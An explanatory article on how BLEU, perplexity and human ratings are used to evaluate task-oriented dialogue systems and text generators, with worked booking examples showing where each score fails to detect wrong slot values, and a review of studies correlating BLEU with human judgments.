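# Perplexity, BLEU and Human Evaluation as Tests of Task-Oriented Dialogue and Text Generation

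## What BLEU and perplexity measure, and what a task-oriented system must do

A task-oriented dialogue system converses with a user to get something done, such as booking a table or changing an order. Researchers have long reported two automatic scores, BLEU and perplexity, as evidence that dialogue systems and other text generators work. BLEU rates a generated text by the word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. Perplexity rates a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, by how well it predicts human-written text. BLEU comes from machine translation and perplexity from speech recognition. Both are easy to obtain, since a computer can calculate them from recorded text with no user present.

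Suppose a user types "Book a table for four people at 7 PM", an example from Ippolito and Diaz's lecture *Task-based conversation* (2026), and the system replies that it has booked the table. BLEU roughly measures how many word sequences the reply shares with what a human agent wrote at the same point in a recorded conversation. Perplexity measures how strongly the model expected the human agent's words. Neither checks whether the table was booked, so somebody has to look in the booking system or ask the user.

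Ippolito and Diaz classify the turns of task-oriented conversations using the philosopher John Searle's types of speech acts. "Your reservation is confirmed" is a declaration, an utterance that changes a state of affairs, because it creates a binding reservation. If the booking system has no such reservation, the reply fails, even if it is well written.

### The parts of a task-oriented system

The classical design for task-oriented systems goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe the design as a form that the system tries to fill in. The form is called a frame, and its blanks, such as number of people, day and time, are called slots. Leaving speech aside, the system has four components.

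The understanding component reads the user's turn and extracts slot values, here people = 4 and time = 19:00. The state tracker records all the values given so far. If a user asks for a cheaper restaurant and then adds "Thai food, somewhere downtown", the state after the second turn is price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre, although the second turn mentions no price. A policy then chooses the system's next dialogue act, a formal record of what a turn does. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's sample conversations, the sentence "Roma is a nice Italian restaurant near the museum" expresses the act inform(name = Roma, type = restaurant, food = Italian, near = museum). The simplest policy asks questions until every slot is full, queries a database and reports the result. A better one also decides when to check its understanding, which protects against errors but makes the conversation longer.

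Generation, the last component, puts the act into words. From recommend(restaurant name = Au Midi, neighborhood = midtown, cuisine = french) it might produce "Au Midi is in Midtown and serves French food" or "There is a French restaurant in Midtown called Au Midi". No training corpus contains every restaurant in every wording, so developers usually delexicalise the text by replacing slot values with placeholders. They train the generator on sentences like "[name] is in [neighborhood] and serves [cuisine] food", then put the real values back into its output.

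A generator can write a smooth sentence and still drop the time of the booking. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, counted such mistakes with a slot error rate:

ERR = (p + q) / N

The slot error rate is ERR = (p + q)/N, where N is the number of slots in the dialogue act, p is the number missing from the sentence and q is the number of redundant ones. If the act has three slots (people, day and time) and the sentence omits the day, ERR is 1/3. Wen and colleagues computed it by exact matching of placeholders, so it cannot cover yes/no slots, such as whether a hotel allows dogs, or slots for which the user has no preference. Jurafsky and Martin use the same name for errors in understanding. If a system reads "10:30" and records 11:30 but gets the person and the room right, its slot error rate is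 also 1/3. Work on generation uses Wen and colleagues' 2015 definition.

Writing a sentence for a given dialogue act is a much narrower task than replying to a user, because the content is already fixed and only the wording is open. For example, one of the generators in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) receives a list of pairs such as INFORM-FOOD and returns a delexicalised sentence such as "I am looking for a FOOD restaurant." It is also fairly easy to collect many wordings of the same content. In the 2015 study, crowd workers wrote about 5,000 utterances for each of two domains, covering 248 distinct acts for restaurants and 164 for hotels, or some twenty to thirty sentences per act.

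A system that replies to a user must decide what to say as well as how to say it. If the user asks for a table at 7, the system might ask which day, offer 7:30 because 7 is full, or book the table and confirm it. Any of these can be right, depending on the database and what the user said earlier, but a recorded conversation contains only one of them.

Language models have since taken over the work of most of the classical components. Ippolito and Diaz describe the current form, in which the model interacts with a search engine, other tools and people. Unlike people, tools usually follow a specification. For the booking request, the model might write a structured call to a table-search tool, read the result, and then either call a booking tool or ask the user a question. The conversation now serves as the state, and the model's next output serves as the policy. Often nobody records dialogue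 acts, so developers lack the list of slots needed to calculate the error rate. In the August 2026 release of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) move the frame-based design to a web-only appendix and list a chapter on agents that they have not yet written. The system must still get the number of people, the day and the time right, and change the booking record accordingly.

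### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 as a substitute for human judges of machine translation. Human evaluation was slow and expensive, and developers who changed their systems daily needed a quick way to tell whether a change had helped. Its premise was that the closer a translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is.

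BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it computes a precision, the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in a reference. Repeating a common word can inflate this precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate translation that consists of the word "the" seven times. Since "the" occurs in the reference, all seven words match and the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. The reference contains "the" twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

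pₙ = clipped n-gram matches in the whole output / all n-grams in the whole output

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so a system has to do reasonably well at all four n-gram lengths. Without the brevity penalty, BP, a system could raise its precision by writing only the few words most likely to match. If c is the length of the output and r is the length of the references, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

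If the reference is "i have booked your table for four at 7 pm" and the system replies "i have booked your table for four for 7 pm", 9 of the reply's 10 words match, because clipping counts "for" only once, as in the reference. For sequences of two, three and four words, the matches are 7 of 9, 5 of 8 and 4 of 7. The product of the four fractions is 1/4, and its fourth root, 0.71, is the BLEU score, since the two sentences are the same length and there is no brevity penalty. A reply that stops after "four" has perfect precision at every sequence length, but the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 10/7), lowers its score to 0.65.

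If another agent had supplied a second reference, "okay a table for four for 7 pm", every n-gram of the system's full reply would occur in at least one reference, and its score would rise from 0.71 to 1. BLEU's designers preferred several references per sentence because each adds legitimate wordings, but researchers often have only one.

Papineni and colleagues summed the matches over the entire test corpus before dividing, so a BLEU score describes a system's output as a whole. A single reply with no four-word match has a four-word precision (p₄) of 0 and therefore a BLEU score of 0. Researchers who apply BLEU to single replies usually add small constants to the counts to avoid this. Scores also depend on how a program splits text into words, so two published scores are comparable only if both teams split it the same way.

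### Perplexity

Perplexity is older than BLEU and comes from speech recognition research in the 1970s, where researchers wanted to measure how hard a recognition task was. Jelinek and colleagues showed in 1977, by counterexample, that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words the grammar allows next was an adequate measure. They proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice", roughly the number of equally likely words among which the recogniser has to choose at each step. Two of their tasks had almost the same vocabulary size, 1,000 and 1,011 words, but word perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41. They also discussed perplexity's weaknesses.

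For a text W of N words (or tokens, the word pieces that current models use),

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity can also be written as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it predicts most of that text well. They also trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two words.

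These comparisons are valid only between models with identical vocabularies, on test text that is absent from the training data. A common test text also helps. In 1992, *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, suggested the Brown Corpus of printed English as the standard for measuring progress and reported a cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, of 1.75 bits per character. By then perplexity, originally a measure of a task's difficulty, was being used to judge the quality of models.

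### How both scores reached dialogue research

In 2011 Alan Ritter, Colin Cherry and Bill Dolan applied statistical machine translation to Twitter, treating a post as the source sentence and a reply as its translation. Neural networks made the idea popular. An encoder-decoder network has one part that condenses the input into numbers and another that writes the output word by word. According to *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (Csáky, 2019), these networks were extended from translation to conversation around 2015. Researchers trained them on film scripts and on posts with their replies, to generate each utterance from the one before it.

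Dialogue researchers adopted machine translation's evaluation methods along with its architecture. If a reply is treated as a translation of its context, the recorded reply serves as the reference and BLEU applies unchanged. Perplexity was even easier to obtain, because the network learns by raising the log-probability of the recorded reply. Perplexity is a simple function of that log-probability, so researchers have it as soon as training ends.

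Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016) adapted the sequence model to task-oriented dialogue in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*. They objected that the chat models could not consult a database, and their own system kept separate state trackers and a database lookup. It helped users find one of 99 restaurants in Cambridge. They trained every part except the lookup on about 680 conversations, in which crowd workers played both customer and assistant at a total cost of about $400. A network wrote a delexicalised sentence, with placeholders for details such as names and phone numbers, and the system filled these in from a matching restaurant. The team computed BLEU on the sentence before the system filled in the details, and reported separately whether the system had found a suitable restaurant and supplied what the user asked for.

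*How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) surveys the usual measures for each component of a dialogue system: intent accuracy for understanding, slot accuracy for state tracking, task success for the policy and BLEU for generation. It also describes a drawback of testing on recorded dialogues. At every turn, the tester gives the system the recorded history, which contains the human agent's earlier replies instead of the system's own, so a mistake in one turn doesn't affect later turns.

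### Validity and two levels of correlation

A measure is valid to the degree that it reflects what people use it to claim. Psychologists distinguish a construct, the quality of interest, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) applied that distinction to 122 studies and found 108 constructs. Different studies used BLEU to measure correctness, fluency or quality, and perplexity to measure fluency, grammaticality or quality. "Correctness" meant true information in some studies and a semantically sound sentence in others. Braggaar and colleagues find perplexity a reasonable proxy for fluency, since fluent sentences resemble other sentences of the language. They are more doubtful about BLEU as a proxy for fluency, because overlap with a reference depends on what the reply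 was supposed to convey as well as on how well it reads.

Researchers usually test a metric's validity by collecting human ratings of the same texts and computing the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that scores and ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The result can depend heavily on what the researchers correlate. In the invented figures below, three systems have each written three replies, and people have rated every reply from 1 to 5.

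| System | Reply 1: BLEU, rating | Reply 2: BLEU, rating | Reply 3: BLEU, rating | Average: BLEU, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 3 | 0.2, 2 | 0.3, 1 | 0.2, 2 |
| B | 0.2, 4 | 0.3, 3 | 0.4, 2 | 0.3, 3 |
| C | 0.3, 5 | 0.4, 4 | 0.5, 3 | 0.4, 4 |

Item-level correlation, computed over the nine pairs of scores for single replies, is exactly 0. System-level correlation, computed over the three pairs of averages, is 1. BLEU would therefore help a developer choose among A, B and C, but it would not help identify the replies that had let a user down. Within each system, replies with lower BLEU scores tend to be better.

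Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for choosing between systems, whereas the question about the table for four concerns a single reply. Comparing systems also provides less evidence about a metric than comparing replies. Nine replies give nine data points, but three systems give only three, and a metric that ordered three systems at random would match the human order one time in six. Agreement with human judgments still tends to be higher at the system level, because averaging over many replies cancels errors that vary from one reply to the next. Averaging does not cancel errors that are consistent across a system's replies, such as low scores for correct but unusual phrasing.

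## What follows from the formulas alone

BLEU and perplexity are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand which mistakes they catch. Suppose a customer asks for a table for two at 7 this evening. The booking goes through, and the human agent in the recorded conversation writes "your table for two is booked for 7 pm today". The examples below use this ten-word sentence as the reference.

### A wrong time and a correct paraphrase

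One system replies "your table for two is booked for 9 pm today" (Reply A). Nine of its ten words match the reference, all except "9". Longer sequences that contain the "9" don't match either, so the reply matches on 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 4 of 7 sequences of four. The reply is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

BLEU = (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) = (1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71

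Another system replies "all done see you both this evening at seven" (Reply B). This is correct, and a customer would understand it, but it has no word in common with the reference, so every precision is 0 and so is the BLEU score. A developer who relied on BLEU would choose the other reply, which gives the customer a time two hours too late.

The harmless slip in the earlier example, "for 7 pm" instead of "at 7 pm", also gave a score of 0.71. BLEU depends only on which words match and where they stand, so any unmatched word in the eighth position of a ten-word reply lowers the score by the same amount. Some variants of the booking message give these results:

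| Reply | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| your table for two is booked for 7 pm tomorrow | No, wrong day | 0.88 |
| your table for two is booked for 9 pm today | No, wrong time | 0.71 |
| your table for two is booked for seven pm today | Yes | 0.71 |
| all done see you both this evening at seven | Yes | 0 |

The wrong day scores higher than the wrong time only because "tomorrow" is the last word. An error in the last word breaks one n-gram of each length, while an error further in breaks several of the longer ones.

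Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn made a more general version of this argument in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). BLEU places no constraint on the order in which matching sequences appear. If a text has k words and b matching word pairs, cutting it wherever a pair fails to match and shuffling the pieces gives (k − b)! arrangements with a similar score. Reply A has 10 words and 7 matching pairs, so it has 3! = 6 arrangements. One of them, "pm today 9 your table for two is booked for", also scores 0.71. The paper's example, an 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs, has 8! = 40,320 arrangements. For some translations in a 2005 evaluation, the number of arrangements exceeded 10⁷³.

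The shuffling argument weakens as output improves, as Callison-Burch and colleagues note, because a text close to its reference has few places where it can be cut and reordered without lowering its score. Current systems rarely produce scrambled sentences, so the argument matters little for them. Substitution is still a problem. BLEU gives every word equal weight, so a missing "7" lowers the score no more than a missing "for" in the same position. It also cannot recognise a synonym that is absent from the references. A fluent but unreliable system produces nearly perfect sentences with one wrong slot value, and BLEU is poorly suited to catching them.

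### More references, smoothing and larger test sets

Suppose there were a second reference, from an agent who wrote "all done see you both at seven this evening". Reply B now matches on every word and many of the longer sequences, and its score rises from 0 to 0.57. That is still below the 0.71 of the reply with the wrong time, even though the second reference is almost identical to Reply B.

Extra references can also raise the score of a wrong reply. Suppose the second agent had mentioned an alternative: "there is also a quieter table for 9 pm today". Reply A now matches this reference on "for 9 pm today" and the first reference on the rest, and its score rises from 0.71 to 0.89. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe the same problem in translation, where a system can get credit for translating one source word twice if each version matches a different reference. They expect the problem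 to grow with the number of references.

The problem is worse in dialogue because correct replies differ in content as well as wording. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), a speaker suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply declines and expresses a wish for something more active. A model's reply, that the film about Turing is out, is just as reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. The paper argues that a conversation has more correct continuations than a source sentence has translations or a fixed dialogue act has wordings. References are therefore most useful when a generator receives its dialogue act as input, because a few dozen wordings may then cover most of what people would write. They help much less when the system chooses the act itself.

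Collecting real alternative replies is expensive. Liu and colleagues report that one group in 2015 instead retrieved 15 additional replies per context from elsewhere in its corpus. In a booking corpus, such replies would contain other customers' times and party sizes.

Smoothing removes the zeros by adding small constants to the counts. Adding 1 to every match count and every total raises Reply B's score from 0 to 0.11. The reply "no idea what you mean please call back later" gets the same score, because it also has nine words and no overlap with the reference. Smoothing makes scores for single replies usable in a correlation, but it adds no information about which reply is correct.

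Scoring over a whole test corpus averages out some of these oddities, but not all. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bookings like this one, and systems X and Y both reproduce the agent's sentence word for word in 900 of them. In the other 100, X gives the wrong time, as in Reply A, while Y confirms the correct booking in the words of Reply B. Pooled over the corpus, X has a BLEU score of 0.97 and Y has 0.90, although Y never misleads anyone. X could give the wrong time in about a third of its replies before its score fell to Y's level. The result would be the same for a million bookings in the same proportions.

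Rare errors also have little effect on BLEU over a large corpus. If X gave the wrong time in only 10 of the 1,000 replies, its BLEU score would be 0.997, so fixing the fault would raise the score by 0.003. Callison-Burch and colleagues say BLEU is unsuitable for measuring improvements that occur rarely in a test corpus.

Delexicalisation replaces values with placeholders, so both the reference and Reply A become "your table for [people] is booked for [time] [day]", and Reply A gets a perfect score of 1. Wen and colleagues computed BLEU this way for their Cambridge restaurant system. This is a sensible way to test the sentence generator by itself, since another component supplies the values. But the score then does not measure whether the values are right, which requires a separate check such as slot error rate or task success.

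### Perplexity on the same ten words

To measure perplexity, the tester gives the model the agent's sentence and records the probability it assigns to each word in turn, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Suppose Model 1 assigns 0.5 to each of the ten words, while Model 2 assigns 0.6 to nine of them and 0.1 to "7", and gives most of the remaining 0.9 to other times.

Model 1: (0.5¹⁰)^(−1/10) = 2.00

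Model 2: (0.6⁹ × 0.1)^(−1/10) ≈ 1.99

Model 2 has the better perplexity, even though it is much more likely to write the wrong time. It gives each of the nine routine words a slightly higher probability than Model 1 does, and together these gains outweigh its much lower probability for the correct time. In a longer text, that probability could be lower still without making Model 2's perplexity worse than Model 1's. In a conversation of 100 tokens, with 0.6 on 99 of them, Model 2 could give the correct time a probability of about seven in a billion and still tie with Model 1.

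Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, found the same pattern in real models. In one of their tests, the prompt is a long list of labelled lines, each with a five-digit number, and the model must report the number on a given line. Most of the expected answer repeats the question, so even a model that could not read the list would predict those words well. Accuracy on the task was closely related to perplexity on the number but had almost no relation to perplexity on the other tokens.

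Fang and colleagues therefore proposed computing perplexity on key tokens only. They find these tokens in ordinary text by measuring how much better a strong model predicts each token when it sees the full context instead of only a short stretch before the token. In a corpus of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended heavily on the long context. On short reasoning texts, however, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports weaker correlations for key-token perplexity (0.60 and 0.62) than for ordinary perplexity (0.82). In a booking system the key tokens are easier to find because they are the slot values. On the token "7" alone, Model 1 has a perplexity of 2 and Model 2 has 10.

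Is averaging the whole problem? Fang and colleagues argue that it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, agree that averaging hides errors but find a second fault in the logarithm. They consider a model that makes yes/no decisions, is right in a share a of cases, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Then

ln(perplexity) = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

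The second term grows without limit as c approaches 1, so a wrong answer costs far more when the model is confident. Three invented models show the effect:

| Accuracy | Probability given to the chosen answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.8 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.74 |
| 91% | 0.999 | 1.86 |

Here perplexity ranks the models in the reverse order of accuracy. Penalising overconfidence can be useful, because a system with reliable probabilities can ask the customer to repeat the time when it is uncertain. But if the system always acts on its most probable answer, the model in the last row serves the customer best.

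Veličković and colleagues also prove that averaging over a long string can hide an error. The proof concerns copying strings of zeros and ones, and covers most current Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If such a model confidently copies arbitrarily long strings of some pattern, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. In a long enough input, one bit barely changes the model's output, so the model still writes the original string. That error adds a bounded amount to the total loss, which log-perplexity divides by the string's length. If the model is completely confident on the original, the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings tends to zero as they get longer. In tests on a small Transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, with a string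 of zeros and the same string ending in a one, the two perplexities converged while the chance of a correct copy fell sharply, though Gemma's results were noisy.

### What perplexity leaves out

Even a perplexity restricted to slot values would measure only the language model, which is one part of a dialogue system. The tester computes it on the human agent's words, so it doesn't depend on how the system picks its own words. Suppose "7" is Model 1's most probable word at that point, with a probability of 0.5. If the system always picks the most probable word, it writes the correct time every time. If it samples words according to their probabilities, it gets the time wrong in about half of its replies. The perplexity is 2.00 in both cases. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that this choice matters for ordinary text. According to Veličković and colleagues, text sampled from only the most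 probable words at each step was better than text from a search for the most probable sequence, even though the sampled text had a lower likelihood.

Some researchers instead compute perplexity on the text a system has generated, usually as a measure of fluency. The system's choice of words then affects the score, but the score is still a poor guide to whether the text is true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to reveal little about any single training example. The private models often generated text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary models' text was more accurate on average.

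Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a system can query a booking database or whether its tool calls fail, because no call is made during the test. A recorded conversation reflects the restaurant's availability on the day of the recording. If the recording confirms a table at 7 pm but 7 pm is full today, the correct reply is to apologize and offer another time, yet a model gets a better perplexity for predicting the recorded confirmation.

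Perplexity can be computed only when the probabilities a system assigns to words are available. A retrieval system, which picks a stored reply instead of writing one, assigns none, which is partly why Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their comparison of dialogue metrics. A system that fills in fixed templates assigns none either. A developer who uses a commercial model through a service that returns text without probabilities can't compute perplexity for it.

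Even where probabilities are available, perplexities are comparable only between models that split the text into the same tokens. Suppose a third model gives the agent's whole sentence the same probability as Model 1, 0.5¹⁰, but splits it into 20 tokens instead of 10. Its perplexity is 1.41 instead of 2.00, although the two models predict the sentence equally well. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), Mielke stated in 2019 that scores are comparable across tokenisers only if one divides the log-probability by something that does not depend on the tokeniser.

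The usual divisor is the number of bytes in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (average negative log-probability per token) / ln 2

The agent's sentence has 43 bytes, counting spaces, and a probability of 0.5¹⁰ corresponds to 10 bits, so both models get 10/43 ≈ 0.23 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) uses an equivalent, byte-level perplexity for models that merge tokens as they run. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* cites a caution from Paloma, a 2024 benchmark for language modelling, that dividing by bytes removes only some of the distortion, so it is better to compare models that share one vocabulary. The conversion changes only the unit, so Model 2 still scores better than Model 1 in bits per byte and still gives the wrong time a higher probability than the right one.

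### Likelihood and the quality of generated text

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, argued generally that a model can have high likelihood, meaning it gives real data high probability, and still generate poor samples, and that a model with low likelihood can generate good ones. Their examples are image models, but most of the reasoning also applies to text.

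A model can generate excellent output and have a poor likelihood. Theis and colleagues describe a lookup table that stores training images and reproduces them. Its output looks real, but it gives almost no probability to new images. Similarly, a dialogue system with a few hundred well-written stock replies may serve customers well, but it gives probability 0 to any reply not on its list. A single such reply in the recorded conversations used for testing makes its perplexity infinite.

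The reverse case is less obvious. Take a good model p and a terrible one q, such as a source of random noise, and build a mixture that uses p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time. Its output is noise in 99 cases out of 100. But the probability that it gives to any real example x is at least 0.01 × p(x), so

ln(0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

The mixture loses at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm), on the whole example. Log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on small colour images, so the loss is negligible there.

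How far this applies to dialogue depends on how many tokens each of the mixture's choices covers. If it chooses once per conversation of 1,000 tokens, the 4.61 nats raise perplexity by less than half a percent. If it chooses afresh for every 20-token reply, perplexity can rise by up to 26%, which a developer would notice. Theis and colleagues also point out that the mixture may work well in applications. Real data are so much more probable under p than under q that, once the mixture conditions on them, its predictions come almost entirely from p. A mixture that chose once per conversation would therefore usually answer sensibly after a long exchange with a human customer, but it would produce noise if it generated a conversation from scratch.

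The example is therefore weaker evidence against perplexity as a test of replies than it first appears. The lookup table is the stronger example for dialogue because it resembles systems that companies run. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a generative model directly on its intended application, which for a booking system is making bookings.

### Why averages can still rank systems

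The scores are still useful for comparing systems. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) describes scores on held-out data as the simplest, least resource-intensive and most easily scaled way to compare models, though they miss some qualitative aspects of behaviour. They also avoid a weakness of benchmarks, whose fixed tasks make it hard to judge performance on anything else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity consistently goes with better results on short-text tasks, though the relation is much weaker for long contexts.

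Wei and Jia (2021) give a statistical defence of automatic metrics in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. Human ratings are right on average, but they vary so much that a small sample can favour the wrong system. An automatic metric's scores vary little from one test set to the next, though they may be biased. When that bias is small and ratings are few, the metric can be better than the ratings at predicting which of two systems people would prefer.

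Wei and Jia compared BLEU's rankings with human rankings on 1,324 pairs of machine translation systems and found that the two disagreed on 14.1% of pairs. They attribute 12.7 percentage points of that to bias, meaning that BLEU would rank those pairs wrongly even with unlimited test data, and only 0.7 to the limited size of the test sets. Their calculation assumes that the human ratings are unbiased, and it covers translation, where the source sentence fixes the content, so dialogue researchers can use the reasoning but not the 12.7-point estimate.

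Systems X and Y in the booking example differ in this kind of bias, since Y loses points for its phrasing on every test set, however large. The bias largely cancels when two systems phrase things alike, such as two versions of the same system, because both lose about the same amount. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore accept BLEU for tracking broad, gradual changes to one system and for comparing systems built on similar strategies, but not for comparing systems built on very different ones. Perplexity comparisons are safest between models with the same tokeniser and decoding rule, on text similar to what they will process in use.

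A single counterexample proves that a better score does not guarantee more correct bookings. It does not show how often real systems score better without booking more accurately. That depends on how frequently the systems get slots wrong and how freely they paraphrase. Callison-Burch and colleagues call their shuffling argument a theoretical point and go on to look for failures in real evaluations.

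How often perplexity and accuracy agree on which model is better can change completely with the test data, even for saved copies of one model. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the copies, so choosing by perplexity would have worked well. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

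## Studies that compare BLEU with human ratings

BLEU can score a reply with the wrong time above a correct one, but we can't tell from an invented example how often this happens with real systems. To find out, researchers run validation studies that correlate BLEU scores with human ratings of real systems' output. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have run such studies every year since 2007. Studies of dialogue and of text generated from data are fewer and smaller, and they found weaker correlations.

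### How a validation study works

Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, recommends copying the procedure of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Raters scored each translation on a slider from 0 to 100, and the organisers adjusted each rater's scores for strictness before averaging them. Wei advises researchers to include weak and strong systems built in different ways, because a metric's results depend heavily on which systems it scores. A system-level correlation needs at least five systems, since it can't be statistically significant with fewer.

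Researchers report both Pearson's correlation, the straight-line measure described earlier, and Spearman's, which applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order matters. Suppose BLEU gives six replies scores of 0.10, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and people rate them 1, 5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6. The first reply comes last on both measures, and BLEU ranks the other five in the reverse of the human order. Pearson's correlation is 0.99 and Spearman's is −0.14. Ratings of dialogue systems often resemble this example, with a few bad replies and many good ones.

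Wei reports that, in translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single sentences. In Chinese-to-English data from 2017, a high BLEU score for a sentence nearly always meant a good translation, since it requires a near-copy of the reference. In one exception, a system translated a two-word sentence, "Lanzmann wrote", but left the name in Chinese characters. Its BLEU score was 0.71, and raters put it far below average. BLEU scores for bad and average translations overlapped heavily.

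Raters also disagree with each other, which limits how well any metric can match them. Researchers often estimate that limit by splitting the raters into two random groups and correlating the groups' average ratings.

### Replies in open conversation

Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. For each conversation they assembled five replies: two from systems that retrieve stored replies, one from a system that generates text, one written by a human annotator, and one chosen at random from elsewhere in the test set. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the rest. Because people had originally written four of the five replies, including the retrieved and random ones, the ratings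 mostly reflect whether a reply fitted the conversation and hardly reflect its fluency.

The Spearman correlation between human ratings and BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. The correlation between the two halves of the raters was about 0.95 on both datasets, so people largely agreed about which replies were good, but BLEU scores reflected little of that agreement. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.36 runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.52, and it should be wider because the replies come in sets of five to the same conversation. The Ubuntu correlation is indistinguishable from zero. No other metric in the study had a significant correlation on Ubuntu, and the researchers think this is because correct answers there contain specific technical words that the models rarely produce. Ubuntu is closer than Twitter to task-oriented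 dialogue, since its users want a problem solved.

Some of the agreement between BLEU and human ratings on Twitter came from words that carry little meaning. When the researchers removed punctuation and common function words, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-4, the standard version, scored only four examples above one billionth. Its ranking of replies therefore depended on the smoothing constants, which allowed one-word and two-word matches to affect the score slightly.

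Reply length also affected BLEU more than it affected human ratings. On Twitter, replies within about six words of the recorded reply's length had an average BLEU-2 of 0.074, against 0.042 for the others, a significant difference. People rated the two groups 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BLEU would give a booking assistant a lower score for confirming in five words what the human agent said in fifteen, even though customers may not mind the shorter reply.

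Liu and colleagues also describe a Twitter exchange in which a user has just learned how many people a stadium holds. Raters liked the proposed reply, "makes sense. thanks!" The recorded reply expresses thanks too, but the two share no two-word sequence, so BLEU-2 is close to zero.

Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, tested whether more references would improve BLEU on Twitter conversations. For each of 2,114 conversations, they retrieved 15 replies that other people had written in similar exchanges and added the original message as another candidate reference. Five crowd workers rated each candidate, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1. Their metric, ΔBLEU, gives each matching n-gram the weight of the highest-rated reference that contains it. If the highest-rated reference for a conversation has a weight of 0.8, an n-gram found only in a reference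 weighted 0.4 gets half credit, and one found only in a reference weighted −0.7 lowers the score.

Weighting references by human ratings fixes a fault described earlier, where an extra reference mentioning a table at 9 pm raised the score of a reply that gave the wrong time. If raters had marked that reference as −1 for this customer, a match on "9" would have lowered the score.

Galley and colleagues compared the metrics with crowd ratings of seven systems. They put the replies into groups of 100 and checked whether raters tended to prefer whichever of two systems scored higher on a metric for the same group.

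| References used | BLEU, Spearman | ΔBLEU, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Those weighted 0.6 or more | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding poor references slightly lowered ordinary BLEU's correlation with human ratings, because BLEU treats every reference as equally good, but it raised ΔBLEU's. Even with scores averaged over 100 replies and people paid to rate about sixteen references for every conversation, ΔBLEU's correlation was below 0.5. Liu and colleagues call this weak to moderate and add that such annotation is often infeasible.

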